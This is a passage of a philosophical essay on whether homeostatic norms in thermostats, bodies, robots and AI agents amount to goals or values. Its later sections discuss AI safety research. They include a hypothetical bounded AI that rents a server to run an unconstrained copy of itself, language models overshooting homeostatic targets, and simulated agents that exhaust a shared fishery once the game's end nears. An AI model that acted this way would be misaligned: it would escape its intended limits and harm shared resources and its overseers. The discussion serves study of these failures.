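| Self-charging robot | the same answer as for the thermostat | at most a partial norm, because it renews its energy but not its parts | a norm for its battery charge |

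Manufacturers keep making a thermostat because earlier ones kept rooms warm. If this counts as selection, a new thermostat could have a goal before anyone switches it on, much as a person can inherit a defence that only their ancestors needed. But the earlier thermostats stayed in production because they pleased customers, so the goal still depends on what people want.

When a tumour's cells run short of oxygen, they can release signals that make new blood vessels grow toward the tumour, and the signals weaken as the supply improves. If the tumour is still small enough to get its oxygen from nearby vessels, this loop may never have acted. A selectionist might attribute some functions to the tumour itself, because cells that divide and survive better multiply at the expense of others within a body. The untested oxygen response would not be one of them, because it has not yet helped any of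 the tumour's cells to compete. The patient inherited the response from ancestors, in whom it supplied healthy tissue. In Hill and colleagues' terms, the patient's body would be making a mistake if it grew vessels for the tumour, because it would be responding to a marker that normally indicates tissue worth saving.

A tapeworm depends on its host's organs and is clearly an organism, so the tumour's dependence on a heart and lungs it didn't make seems a weak reason for an upkeep theorist to deny that it has goals. If the tumour does count as a system, the same vessels can help maintain it and help destroy the patient. Their growth then serves a goal of the tumour and works against the patient's, which isn't a contradiction as long as we say which system we mean.

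A final example is a cleaning robot that returns to its charging dock when its battery falls to 20 per cent. Unlike the torpedo, it has to keep drawing energy from its surroundings to stay active, but it doesn't make or repair its motor, wheels or battery. If it runs flat, it can sit in a cupboard for a year and work again once somebody charges it, whereas an animal that runs out of energy dies and decays. If a robot also made and fitted its own replacement parts, an upkeep theorist would have little reason left to deny it goals. People would still have built its first parts, but this wouldn't set it apart from an animal, which doesn't make its own first cell.

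Suppose the owner puts the robot on its dock every evening, so its charge never falls to 20 per cent. It would still return by itself if she forgot, so on Bauer's account it has an unstressed norm. An upkeep theorist who accepts that a mechanism in the body contributes by being ready can't dismiss the robot's norm just because it is idle. The stronger objection is that the robot does nothing to maintain the parts that make recharging possible, even when it recharges itself.

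## When a norm counts as a value

A heater can hold a room at 20 °C without caring about the warmth or benefiting from it. So a norm isn't obviously a value, even when it is real and belongs to the system itself. A norm that has never been tested may seem an especially poor candidate, because nothing has happened that the system could have minded.

### What people value while they sleep

When a mother who values her daughter's safety is in a dreamless sleep, she doesn't think about her daughter, feel anything for her or do anything to protect her. Yet she still seems to value her daughter's safety, just as she does on a quiet afternoon when nothing threatens her daughter. A similar argument may apply to norms.

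1. A norm is a disposition to correct, so it can exist without being under strain.
2. People keep their values while they are asleep, and while nothing threatens what they value.
3. A value can therefore also exist at a time when nothing is putting it under strain.
4. So the fact that a norm is unstressed doesn't show that it isn't a value.

The argument shows only that being untested doesn't stop a norm from being a value, just as being asleep doesn't stop someone from being a doctor. It doesn't prove that norms are values.

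The mother also differs from the backup heater because she has acted on her concern thousands of times, while the heater has never come on. A closer comparison to the heater is a man who has never had a chance to betray his friend. Most people would call him loyal if he would refuse such a chance. But he has probably enjoyed his friend's company and gone out of his way to help. His loyalty has affected what he does without being tested, while the heater's norm has not yet affected anything the heater does.

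It is harder to find a value that has had no effect. Suppose that a woman grows up without hearing of torture and is horrified when she first reads about it. She may have been opposed to torture all along, or she may have acquired the value as she read. We can't tell which from her horror, since she would feel it either way. Testing a system that learns raises the same problem, because the system might acquire the norm during the test. If the woman already cared about other people's pain, it seems reasonable to say that she had the value and was applying it to a new case. The backup heater, by contrast, has no wider concern from which its norm of 12 °C could follow.

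### Whether trouble reveals values or creates them

People often say that they didn't know how much they valued their health until they lost it. They mean that the loss revealed a value they already had. A stronger claim is that nobody values anything until something is wrong. If that were true, the illness would have created the value, and they wouldn't have valued their health before it.

The American philosopher John Dewey sometimes seems to make the stronger claim. In a passage from *Theory of Valuation* (1939), quoted in *Inconsistent Presuppositions of Dewey's Pragmatism* (Self, 1976), he writes that people prize and care for things "only when it is necessary to bring something into existence" that is lacking, or to preserve something under threat. Read literally, the passage implies that someone whose health has never been in danger doesn't yet prize it.

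Other parts of Dewey's work suggest a weaker claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy* explains that he distinguished valuing from evaluating. Valuing is a tendency to act for or against something. It includes impulses and habits that people barely notice, such as a baby turning toward a voice or an adult using a fork. Evaluating begins when a habit or impulse stops working and a person has to ask whether the thing is worth pursuing. On this reading, a person can value something before any trouble leads them to evaluate it.

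McDonald argues in *Dewey's Theory of Values* that, for Dewey, value is a quality that anything can have, and is distinct from the activity of prizing or judging it. People form their general idea of health as a good by studying disease and how to overcome it, but it doesn't follow that health became good only when somebody fell ill. Scholars still dispute how Dewey's immediate valuing relates to the inquiry that follows, and Eames notes in *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive* that Dewey admitted having gone too far in separating them.

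The encyclopedia illustrates his view with a woman who eats ice cream out of habit and gets a stomach ache. She discovers she can't digest lactose, compares the alternatives, and decides lactose-free ice cream is better than taking pills. Her stomach ache seems to have revealed one value and helped create another. She presumably preferred a comfortable stomach all along, though she may never have thought about it. She began to prefer lactose-free ice cream only when she looked for a solution.

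Even the passage that Self quotes fits this order of events. Dewey says that desires arise when a lack prevents someone from carrying out "an active tendency", and the tendency must exist before anything can get in its way. He also rejected the idea that people are at rest until they feel some deficit, observing that children are constantly in motion even when they have no particular purpose. Trouble interrupts and redirects activity already going on. Still, the earlier activity need not express a value. A smoker's habit of reaching for a cigarette is also an active tendency, but he may wish he didn't have it.

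Geoffrey Vickers, an English lawyer and administrator who wrote about human organisations as systems, also thought that people have standards before anything goes wrong. Belshaw, in *TB872*, quotes Vickers's account of an "appreciative system", which consists largely of categories for classifying experience and criteria for valuing it. The criteria tacitly determine what a person notices, so the person must have them before noticing a problem. For example, a committee member may not realise that she expects her colleagues to consult her until one of them fails to.

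This kind of mismatch may not show which standard wasn't met. The committee member might be upset because she wants influence, because she thinks colleagues owe one another respect, or because the decision was bad. Vickers compared such feedback to the return of an undelivered letter, which tells the sender little except that it didn't arrive. He also wrote that people change when they put into words what they "suppose" was waiting to be expressed a moment before. So when the committee member says she has always valued being consulted, she may be partly reporting a value and partly forming it.

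The French philosopher and physician Georges Canguilhem made both kinds of claim about the body in *The Normal and the Pathological* (1943, extended in 1966). On how people find out about norms, he held that they recognise norms as norms only when something breaks them. He discussed the surgeon René Leriche's description of health as life in the silence of the organs. A healthy person has no reason to think about her kidneys, and physiologists discovered much of what healthy organs do by studying sick ones.

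Canguilhem also claimed that organisms set norms, and he didn't think they need illness to do it. A living thing seeks some conditions and avoids others, and he regarded this as an unconscious way of giving them value. He saw health as the ability to tolerate changes in one's surroundings and to establish new norms when the old ones no longer work, rather than as matching an average. Sick organisms also have norms, but theirs hold in a narrower range of conditions. One of his examples is a nurse with low blood pressure who does her job without difficulty and learns of her condition only when she feels unwell on holiday in the mountains.

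This lets Canguilhem criticise norms in a way that Bauer can't. When the body's defences against low glucose weaken, Bauer sees only a new norm, but Canguilhem could call it a worse one, because the person can now cope safely with fewer circumstances. On Canguilhem's account, untested norms also clearly matter, because the nurse's health depended on what she could tolerate even while she stayed at low altitude. But tolerance is not a reliable measure of what is good for someone, since a heavy drinker comes to tolerate more alcohol without becoming healthier.

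Trouble often seems to reveal something that was already true of a person. Suppose a cook and an accountant both lose their sense of smell, and the cook is devastated while the accountant is only mildly annoyed. Their loss is the same, so the difference must lie partly in what they were like beforehand. Someone who thinks a norm becomes a value only when it is tested could reply that the cook was merely ready to start valuing her sense of smell. The word can be used that way if valuing something means attending to it or making an effort for it. It is much less plausible that her sense of smell wasn't good for her until she lost it, since she had used it every day to earn her living. So trouble may be necessary for some kinds of caring, but not for a state to be good for someone.

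### What a value might need besides a norm

If lack of strain doesn't disqualify a norm, something else must distinguish a mother's concern for her daughter from a heater's setting. Dewey required more than a tendency to act. He thought that people should test their desires by considering the conditions and consequences of acting on them, and then by finding out whether they value the results. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse, reviewing *Theory of Valuation*, objected that this test examines means and consequences but can't show that the ends are desirable. Fascists could take full account of their resources and risks, and succeed, but they would still desire oppression.

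Dewey answered that people would revise such desires once they saw how those desires had served a small group and harmed everyone else. Marcuse thought this was too optimistic and assumed in advance that freedom is better than its opposite. His objection is strong against a theory of what is good overall. A theory of what is a value *for* a particular system is more modest, because a state can be good for its bearer, or matter to it, and still be bad for everyone else.

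The philosopher David Lewis proposed a stricter condition in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). He argued that to value something is to desire to desire it. An addict who wishes he had no craving for his drug desires it without valuing it. Lewis then defined a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. By this he meant the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing, which roughly means vividly imagining what it would be like.

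This account depends on what people *would* want, so it allows for values that nobody has tested or even considered. But it requires a different disposition from the one that makes a norm. A thermostat is disposed to correct the temperature but has no desires about its setting. The body's norms can also conflict with what a person wants to want, as when hunger drives a dieter to eat. A core temperature of 37 °C would probably count as a value on Lewis's account, because people who vividly imagined a lasting temperature of 41 °C would want to go on preferring 37. It would count because of their attitude to the two states, not because their bodies shiver and sweat.

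The condition also excludes creatures that seem to care about things. A dog probably has no desires about its desires, but it seems wrong to conclude that it values nothing. Someone could require only ordinary desires instead, but they would then have to explain why a dog's attraction to food is a desire and a thermostat's response to cold is not. Vividly imagining a way of life might also change what a person wants, so that the ideal conditions would create the value they were supposed to reveal.

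The American philosopher Mark Bedau argued in 1992 that teleology always involves something good, and that theories of goals go wrong when they leave this out. In one of his examples, a stick floating down a stream touches a rock, and its position there helps create a backwash that pins it in place. Nobody thinks the stick stays there *in order to* create the backwash, and Bedau argues that this is because creating it does the stick no good.

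The cyberneticists called a norm a goal and left open whether it was also a value. If Bedau is right, that is the wrong order, because a system can't have a goal in the full sense unless something good is involved. On this view, the mere fact that a system corrects toward a state can't show that the state is good. Those who think goals are simply dispositions will reject the requirement that something good be involved, since the backup heater would then have no goal of its own. They could still accept it as a requirement for values. The lowered threshold at which the body defends against low glucose would then be a norm of the body but a doubtful value.

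It is hard to say what makes a state good for a system. If a state is good for a system when it helps the system maintain itself, then plants and bacteria have values, and ordinary thermostats don't. Many philosophers would find that too broad, because they think nothing can be good or bad for a thing that isn't sentient, meaning that it can't have experiences such as pleasure and pain. Utilitarians since Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill have held that such experiences are what matters morally.

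The sentience condition must require only the capacity for experience, or the mother would lose her values in dreamless sleep. The condition also doesn't imply that a sentient being cares about all of its norms. People don't feel the acidity of their blood, and most never think about it. Someone who accepts the condition can still say that stable acidity is good for people as a means, because a large enough change would make them suffer or die. On this view, the body's norms are good because of the experiences they make possible.

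Plants are a harder case, because drought seems to be bad for an oak. A defender of the sentience condition could compare this to saying that rust is bad for a knife. Self discusses the related judgment that a blunt knife is a bad knife. He argues that a test can show that a knife doesn't cut, but not that it *ought* to, so the concept of a knife must already contain a standard. Likewise, the heater with the cut wire is a bad backup heater. But the cut wire isn't bad *for* the heater, and the standard seems to come from the people who make and use such things. Nobody made oaks for a purpose, so this explanation works less well for them. Anyone who insists on sentience has to say either that drought harms the oak in a sense that doesn't involve value, or that people who call drought bad for the oak are expressing their own concern for trees.

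### Miller's case for the values of the body

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller defends a much wider use of the word "value". Writing for people who work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values, he complained that they attend to what people's brains prefer and neglect what he calls the values of the body.

Miller's main argument starts from a thermostat, which in the language of control theory has the goal of keeping a house within some range of temperatures. It can have this goal without feeling anything. If a thermostat has a goal, so does every homeostatic mechanism in the body, including those that regulate temperature, blood glucose and muscle mass. Miller concludes that the whole body is a system of "embodied motivations", which include values, preferences and goals. Evolution produced these goals, and biologists can discover them by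 studying what the body's parts do. He borrows the term "revealed preferences" from economics, where it refers to the preferences people show through their choices.

The step from thermostats to homeostatic mechanisms is reasonable if a goal is just a disposition to reach or keep a state. The argument is weak where it groups goals with preferences and values. It shows at most that the body has goals in the sense that a thermostat does. To reach the conclusion about values, Miller needs a further premise, either that every goal is a value or that the body's goals have something the thermostat's goal lacks.

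Miller also notes that people are unaware of most of what their bodies do, which is why anatomists had to dissect corpses and physiologists had to run experiments. Sentience may also be less confined to the brain than it seems. The gut has its own nervous system, which can operate independently of the brain and is capable of simple learning. It has some 200 to 600 million neurons, compared with about 10 million in a zebrafish and 300 million in a pigeon. Miller doesn't know whether the gut is sentient, and the number of neurons can't settle this. But if it were, some of its norms might matter to something other than the person.

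He also calculates that the brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass, 1 per cent of its cell types and half a per cent of its cells. If organs voted in proportion to these figures, the brain would always lose. But size is a poor measure of interests. If a man gained 20 kilograms of fat, the interests of his fat cells would not count for more.

Miller's most interesting cases are those in which a person's wishes conflict with the body's norms.

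| Case | What the person wants | What the body's norms favour | Which Miller leans toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anorexia | a teenager believes she is overweight and refuses to eat | food, before her heart or blood chemistry fails | the body |
| Combat training | a jiu-jitsu student tells a robot partner to attack as hard as it can | joints and blood vessels without serious injury | the body |
| Diet | more doughnuts | more nutritious food | he leaves it open |
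| Terminal illness | an end to severe, lasting pain | continued life | the person |
| Self-sacrifice | a firefighter risks death to save others | survival | probably the person |

These cases show that what someone says at a particular moment is an incomplete guide to what is good for them, but not that the body has values of its own. The jiu-jitsu student doesn't want a broken elbow, so a partner needs to understand her joints to respect *her* wishes. The teenager with anorexia may later be glad that somebody helped her to eat, and starvation will cause her suffering and could kill her. Lewis's account, a concern for sentience or an appeal to her good as a living thing could each explain why others shouldn't simply defer to her refusal.

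The case of terminal illness is harder for Miller. The patient's heart and lungs resist death just as the teenager's do, but Miller thinks doctors should probably honour the patient's wish to stop suffering. The body's norms favour survival in both cases, so they can't explain why the two call for different treatment. The difference seems to depend on whether the person holds the wish on reflection and on what further life would be like. Miller gives no general rule for when the body should prevail, and any such rule would probably rely on considerations like these.

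His view does have a practical advantage with people who can't express their wishes. The bodies of infants, coma patients and people with advanced dementia still regulate temperature, breathing and glucose, and the norms of those systems can be good evidence of what the person needs. But like a fuel gauge reading, these norms can be evidence of a need without being values.

In September 2022, Miller also asked his Twitter followers whether human bodies literally have implicit, unconscious values and preferences. Of the 1,553 people who answered, 35 per cent thought that they do, 40 per cent thought that they don't, and 9 per cent thought that they do only metaphorically. He warned against taking the result too seriously. Only about 1 per cent of his 123,900 followers replied, and he described his typical follower as a centrist American man. A bigger weakness than the number of replies is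 that the respondents chose themselves and came from the audience of someone with a known interest in evolution. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about two and a half percentage points. The poll also combined values with preferences, so a person who accepted one and not the other had no clear answer to give. At best, it shows that many people find the idea neither obviously true nor absurd.

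### The thermostat objection

Miller uses the thermostat to make bodily values seem plausible, but a critic can reply that the comparison makes the idea seem absurd. If anything that keeps a variable near a norm has values, then so do all thermostats and toilet cisterns with float valves.

One response is to accept this and add that the values are very slight. This position is consistent, because a thing might have values without anyone having a duty to respect them. But saying that the liver has values would then mean only that it has norms, which the critic never denied. If such values did have moral weight, a company could do good by filling a warehouse with a million thermostats set to the temperature the warehouse already had. The million norms would hold perfectly for years without any strain, but hardly anyone would think the company had done any good. A householder could also meet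 a thermostat's norm in a cold room just as well by turning down the dial as by heating the room.

Another response is that only living things have values, perhaps because only they have a good of their own. This avoids the warehouse problem, but it gives up Miller's main argument. If thermostats have goals but no values, then the body's resemblance to a thermostat is a reason to think the body has goals, but not that it has values. The claim that it has values would need separate support, either from how the organism maintains itself or from its evolutionary history.

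Evolutionary history is a risky choice, because natural selection favours reproduction as well as survival. Miller mentions the view that, from the genes' perspective, the rest of the body exists to serve the ovaries and testes. A woman who decides not to have children would then be acting against a value of her body, even if she had no wish for children after the fullest reflection. *The Beginning and the End* (Vidal, 2013) points out that people are free to choose against the ends that evolution favoured. It also uses "cybernetic values" in another sense, for what a goal-directed system needs to survive, such as energy reserves, accurate senses and the power to act. In that sense, a full refrigerator serves a person's values. This usage is helpful for describing needs, but needing a working sensor is different from caring about what it measures.

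A third possibility is that a norm counts as a value only in a system complex enough to weigh it against other norms. Vickers held that a person's criteria are related, so that a change in one is likely to affect others. A thermostat has only one norm, whereas someone who values both honesty and kindness sometimes has to give up one for the other, and may regret it. Vickers thought that a moral character set human systems apart, and he would not have attributed values to every feedback system. Ing's *Moral character in human systems (Geoffrey Vickers)* contrasts him with the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who thought that morality, if it enters at all, must enter through processes found in every system.

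This sort of complexity seems to be common among values, but not enough to make a norm a value. A building's control system can trade off temperature, humidity and the price of electricity, yet it doesn't seem to care about any of them. The human body also trades one norm off against another. For example, blood vessels in the skin can stay narrow to maintain blood pressure even though the body needs to lose heat. The body is at least as complex as the building's system, but its trade-offs involve no regret unless the person learns of them.

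Someone who has always lived at sea level has probably never had to breathe much harder for lack of oxygen. If she learned that her body was ready to do so, she would almost certainly want to keep that ability. It could save her life in the mountains, and she could suffer without it. The ability therefore satisfies the conditions based on reflection, on her good and on sentience, although it has never been under strain. It satisfies each of them because of something about her other than the norm itself. The backup heater's norm is just as real, but warmth does the heater no good, and the heater has no feelings or desires. This would still be true if someone switched off the main heating on a freezing night and put the heater's norm under strain for the first time.

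## Homeostatic goals in artificial agents

A machine can seem to pursue a goal that isn't written into its program. In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), the blogger Yvain describes a robot with a camera and a laser. It moves forward a fixed distance, sweeps its camera around and measures how much blue is in the image. If the blue passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires at that part of the scene and moves on. An observer would say its goal is to rid the world of blue objects.

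Yvain then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector produces a blue hologram. The robot fires through the hologram every time and never at the projector. Teaching it how projectors work would make no difference, because its program doesn't use that knowledge. If somebody fits it with a lens that makes yellow things look blue, it shoots yellow things and does nothing to prevent or undo the change. Yvain concludes that the robot carries out behaviour and isn't minimising anything. If a government department built it to attack enemies in blue uniforms, that goal belonged to the department.

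A defender of control theory replied that the robot is a control system whose controlled variable is the number of blue objects. On this view, the norm is zero, the laser reduces the error, and the robot doesn't also need the goal of being the best possible destroyer of blue objects. Yvain objected that the program contains no count of blue objects and only makes the robot fire when it sees blue. But a thermostat on a workbench looks much the same, since warming its sensor just opens a switch. It controls temperature only when connected to a heater that warms the air around the sensor.

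The control-theory reply seems right that the robot is a control system but wrong about which variable it controls. The lens serves as a test for the controlled variable, and the result suggests that the robot controls the amount of blue in its camera image. If so, the hologram is a disturbance that the robot's laser can't remove, and the robot with the lens fitted is like a heater with a faulty sensor.

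Yvain's standard for a goal was stricter. He thought a robot that really had the goal of killing terrorists would stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make cars. By that standard, thermostats have no goals, and neither do the body's defences against low blood glucose, which a single afternoon of low glucose can weaken. The standard is reasonable for goals that an agent understands and protects, but too strict for goals in general. In a world with nothing blue in it, a working robot that shoots blue objects and one with a broken laser would both sweep their cameras for years without firing, but only the working robot would have a latent goal.

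### Reward as movement toward a norm

Programmers fixed the robot's responses in advance. In reinforcement learning, a program instead tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each, and gradually learns to choose actions that bring more reward over time. To give such an agent a homeostatic objective, its designers need a reward that favours reaching a norm but not going past it.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed a reward of this kind to explain how animals learn to meet their bodily needs. Let hᵢ be the current level of each regulated variable and hᵢ* its norm. The "drive" D measures how far the whole state is from the norms:

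D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The numbers m and n determine how steeply the drive grows. When both are 2, it is ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for an action is the amount by which the action reduces the drive:

reward = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose a robot's norms are a battery charge of 80 per cent and a motor temperature of 30 °C, and its designers count ten percentage points of charge as equal to one degree. At 50 per cent and 34 °C, the robot is three units from its charge norm and four from its temperature norm, so its drive is √(3² + 4²), or 5.

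| What the robot does | Charge | Temperature | Drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 50% | 34 °C | 5 | – |
| cools its motor | 50% | 30 °C | 3 | 2 |
| charges its battery | 80% | 30 °C | 0 | 3 |
| waits | 80% | 30 °C | 0 | 0 |
| keeps charging | 90% | 30 °C | 1 | −1 |

If the agent charged first, it would earn 1 for charging and 4 for cooling, so the total would still be 5. At the norms, no action earns a positive reward, but the objective remains. If the battery later ran down to 60 per cent, recharging it to 80 would earn a reward of 2.

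This seems to leave a loophole. The robot could run its battery down to 60 per cent on purpose, at a reward of −2, and then earn 2 by recharging. It would lose nothing by straying from its norm. Keramati and Gutkin show that the loophole closes if later rewards count for less. Multiply the reward at each successive step by another factor of γ, a number below 1. The total is then

Σ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗDₜ₊₁

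where both sums start at t = 0. The starting drive D₀ is fixed, so the agent gets the most reward by keeping its later drives as small as possible, with earlier ones counting most. If γ is 0.9, running the battery down and recharging it at the next step brings −2 + 0.9 × 2, or −0.2, which is worse than staying at 80 per cent. Without discounting, the total depends only on the first and last states, however far the agent strays in between.

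An agent with this kind of reward can also learn to act before an error occurs. Keramati and Gutkin modelled an experiment in which animals received a signal before a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Their simulated agents learned the same response. Withholding an expected disturbance can therefore reveal corrective effort that a steady reading had hidden.

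Learning complicates the idea of a latent goal, because the norm is in the reward rule while the tendency to correct has to be learned. Suppose the robot starts at both norms, nothing disturbs it, and it never tries an action that moves it away from them. Its reward is always zero, just as it would be if it had no objective, and it never learns to recharge. Its designers have given it an objective, but it doesn't yet have the disposition to meet it, so on the dispositional account it has no latent goal. In practice, learning agents usually try some actions at random, which can move them away from their norms often enough for them to learn how to return.

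A goal that is already met may also have no effect on an agent's simulated feelings. In the model in *A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect* (2026), the intensity of affect, roughly emotional feeling, is proportional both to the gap between the situation and a goal and to the goal's worth to the agent. If there is no gap, the cycle that leads to action stops, and even a goal with a very high worth produces no affect until a gap appears.

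### The case for bounded objectives

Homeostatic objectives might also make AI systems safer. In *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) argues that tests of AI safety have neglected them. Discussions of AI risk often feature an imaginary "paperclip maximiser", which makes as many paperclips as it can at the expense of everything else. Pihlakas points out that organisms don't treat their needs this way. They need only a limited amount of water, and drinking too much harms the same need that drinking serves.

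He suggests giving an agent several targets and penalising the squared distance from each:

reward = −Σ wᵢ(targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

where wᵢ is the weight of each objective. With equal weights of 1, two deviations of 5 cost 50, while a deviation of 10 and one of 0 cost 100. Cutting a deviation from 10 to 9 gains 19, but cutting one from 1 to 0 gains only 1. The agent therefore does best to attend to whatever is furthest from its target, and it gains nothing by doing more once it has met them all. Pihlakas expects such an agent to be easier to interrupt and correct, because less depends on any single objective.

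Squaring also penalises large deviations very heavily, so a deviation of 100 carries a penalty of 10,000. Pihlakas recognises that somebody could manipulate an agent by pushing one of its variables far from its target. A badly chosen target could also do harm. An agent that behaves moderately near its norms might therefore take drastic action far from them, and ordinary use might never reveal this.

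A reader of Pihlakas's proposal objected that a bounded agent might build an unbounded one. An AI might want exactly 100 paperclips in a bin but find every thought and action slightly unpleasant. It wouldn't bother to build a fortress around the bin, but it could rent a server and run a copy of itself without this aversion. The copy would keep working to raise the probability that the bin holds 100 paperclips from 99.99 to 99.9999 per cent. Giving the original AI other objectives might not help, since it could pursue those while its copy built the fortress.

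Pihlakas agreed that this could happen and said that homeostasis is only one of several properties a safe agent needs. He argued that the copy would have a downside for the original, which would be responsible for whatever the copy did. He also said that powerful agents should have many objectives, and that a well-designed copy would stop strengthening the walls once the resources were more useful for other objectives. He added that someone who orders 100 paperclips probably doesn't want exactly 100 to stay in the bin forever.

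His reply works only if the harm done by the copy counts as an error under one of the original's norms. Being legally responsible won't restrain an AI if that responsibility has no bearing on any of its norms. The objection seems strong against an agent with a single bounded objective, because limiting the norm doesn't limit how much effort the agent puts into correcting errors.

### Homeostatic tests of language models

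Pihlakas built eight simulated environments to show how agents can fail at such objectives, for example by pushing a homeostatic variable ever higher or using up a shared resource. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) then tested related principles on two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. At each step, the model received the current figures and its latest reward, then replied with amounts to consume. Each model had ten trials of 100 steps per task.

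Both models mostly kept one variable near its target despite random changes. With two independent variables, they often did well at first and then pushed one far above its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini had both variables within nine units of their targets at steps 39 to 41. It then kept adding to the second variable, which needed no increase and ended 227 units above its target. In another trial, the second variable was already about 300 units too high when the model began adding 15, then 20, then 25. By step 99 it was adding 325, and the variable was 10,984 units above its target.

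In another task, the models divided ten units per step between two objectives, each with diminishing returns. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku soon put all its units into the first objective, which finished at 1,076 while the second remained at 154. A hint to balance the two improved results considerably but did not prevent every failure.

*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports that a model sometimes "neglected" a homeostatic variable, meaning that it stopped compensating for random changes. The target was still in its instructions but no longer governed its replies, rather like the dial on the backup heater with the cut wire.

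One hypothesis is that the models fall back on maximising a single objective when they are uncertain. A later version of *BioBlue* suggests instead that they increasingly copy patterns in their own recent replies. This fits the sequence of 15, 20 and 25 better, since a maximiser would have no obvious reason to increase its consumption by only five units at a time. But it doesn't explain why the failures occur only with several objectives, and the paper leaves that question open. Both models are small and date from 2024, and the published examples were chosen to illustrate failures, so the results are weak evidence about newer systems or about how often such failures happen.

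The norm can also come from outside the agent at every step. In *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026), researchers had five language models control a heater and a fan for about six hours to track a changing target temperature. Every minute, a model received the current, surrounding and target temperatures. Good control would show that a model can follow a norm it is given, but not that it has a norm of its own.

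### Attempts to measure goal-directedness

Some researchers have tried to measure how goal-directed an AI system is. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can do this objectively. They criticise measures based on a system's behaviour and those based on its internal states.

Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a behavioural measure of goal-directedness in 2024. By this measure, a system is goal-directed toward an outcome to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it optimises that outcome. A mouse that always takes the best route to a piece of cheese scores highly, and one that wanders at random gets the minimum score.

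Rajcic and Søgaard then take the cheese away. Every route is now equally good, so a mouse looking for cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering about. They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that the mouse will end up in whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues' measure is zero when a system can't affect what happens, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that whether the mouse affects the outcome depends on how the researcher models the situation.

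The backup heaters raise the same problem. While the main systems work, neither backup affects the temperature, so both would score zero. On a freezing night with the main systems off, only the intact backup would score above zero. A score of zero while the main systems work is therefore no evidence against a latent goal. Scores depend on the conditions, but researchers can state those conditions and repeat one another's tests.

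In 2025 Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed estimating what a model can do and then measuring how fully it uses that ability for a task. This helps distinguish a model that can't do something from one that can but doesn't. It is less helpful for the heater with the cut wire, which can't heat at all, so dividing the ability it uses by the ability it has would give 0/0.

A harder problem is how specifically to describe a goal. The mouse might want cheese, this particular piece of cheese, cheese now rather than tomorrow, or relief from hunger. Scheffler's difficulty with the cat at the mousehole is similar. Experimenters can rule out some descriptions, for instance by swapping one piece of cheese for another, but they can always invent a more specific one that fits the same behaviour, which is a good reason to doubt that any test will find the single correct description. Some descriptions are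 still better than others, because a mouse that ignores cheese whenever it has eaten probably isn't collecting cheese for its own sake.

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice whose best moves depend on each other's. The computation needed to find the mice's best strategies grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, which is a serious practical limit. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge, though, that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

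The other approach is to look inside the system. In 2024, Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera trained classifiers to recognise goal-directedness from a model's internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard object that different systems can pursue the same goal through very different internal states. A goal may also depend partly on the surroundings, as when a mouse finds cheese by searching for something yellow.

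Rajcic and Søgaard tested the idea by training up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks. They then trained other classifiers, called probes, to tell from a network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly.

The experiment doesn't support quite such a broad conclusion. A network's weights fully determine how it responds to any input, so a researcher could probably identify its task by running it on examples of both tasks. The information is in the weights even if the probes can't extract it, so the task may be like an implicit norm. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that the type of probe might be to blame, although linear and non-linear probes both failed. In addition, their probes used weights, whereas Xu and Rivera's classifiers used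 internal activity.

Rajcic and Søgaard hold that a score for goal-directedness describes how well a researcher's model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. This is too sceptical for the backup heaters, because the wire is cut whatever model anyone uses. Their warning is more convincing for a language model, where nobody has agreed in advance on the controlled variable or the range of conditions. They accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, but recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations.

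### Objectives that ordinary use does not reveal

A 2026 simulation shows that a long record of steady behaviour can be misleading. *Theory of Scene* reports on language-model agents that share a fishery in the GovSim simulation. The stock recovers if they leave enough fish, and it regrows most when they keep it at full capacity. Agents using the paper's coordination method sustained their harvest through a game of 120 rounds, ten times the usual length. They knew when the game would end, and they exhausted the stock in the final rounds, when they no longer had any reason to preserve it.

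In the first hundred rounds, the agents' behaviour is equally consistent with a homeostatic goal of keeping the fishery full and with a goal of catching as many fish as possible over the whole game. The two goals would lead to different behaviour only near the end. A researcher could distinguish them earlier by telling the agents in round 50 that the next round would be the last. If the agents then emptied the fishery, they had been keeping it full only to increase their total catch.

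*Theory of Scene* also describes a premature collapse in which the agents harvested almost exactly the sustainable half in ordinary rounds, then took nearly everything in a single round. There was no gradual decline to warn an observer, unlike in the *BioBlue* trials, where a variable often drifted further from its target over many steps.

The fishery results show that apparent moderation can depend on conditions that don't change in ordinary use. They don't show that the agents had a secret objective, since a larger catch was the measure of success throughout. They also don't show that a model would keep such an objective in other settings.

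Language models may also have norms that nobody wrote down. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that they absorb ethical values implicitly, because authors usually write about arguments and actions that their readers will find acceptable. When a model completes the sentence "Killing innocent people is", the patterns it has learned make some endings much more likely than others. It doesn't list every possible ending and score each with an explicit formula.

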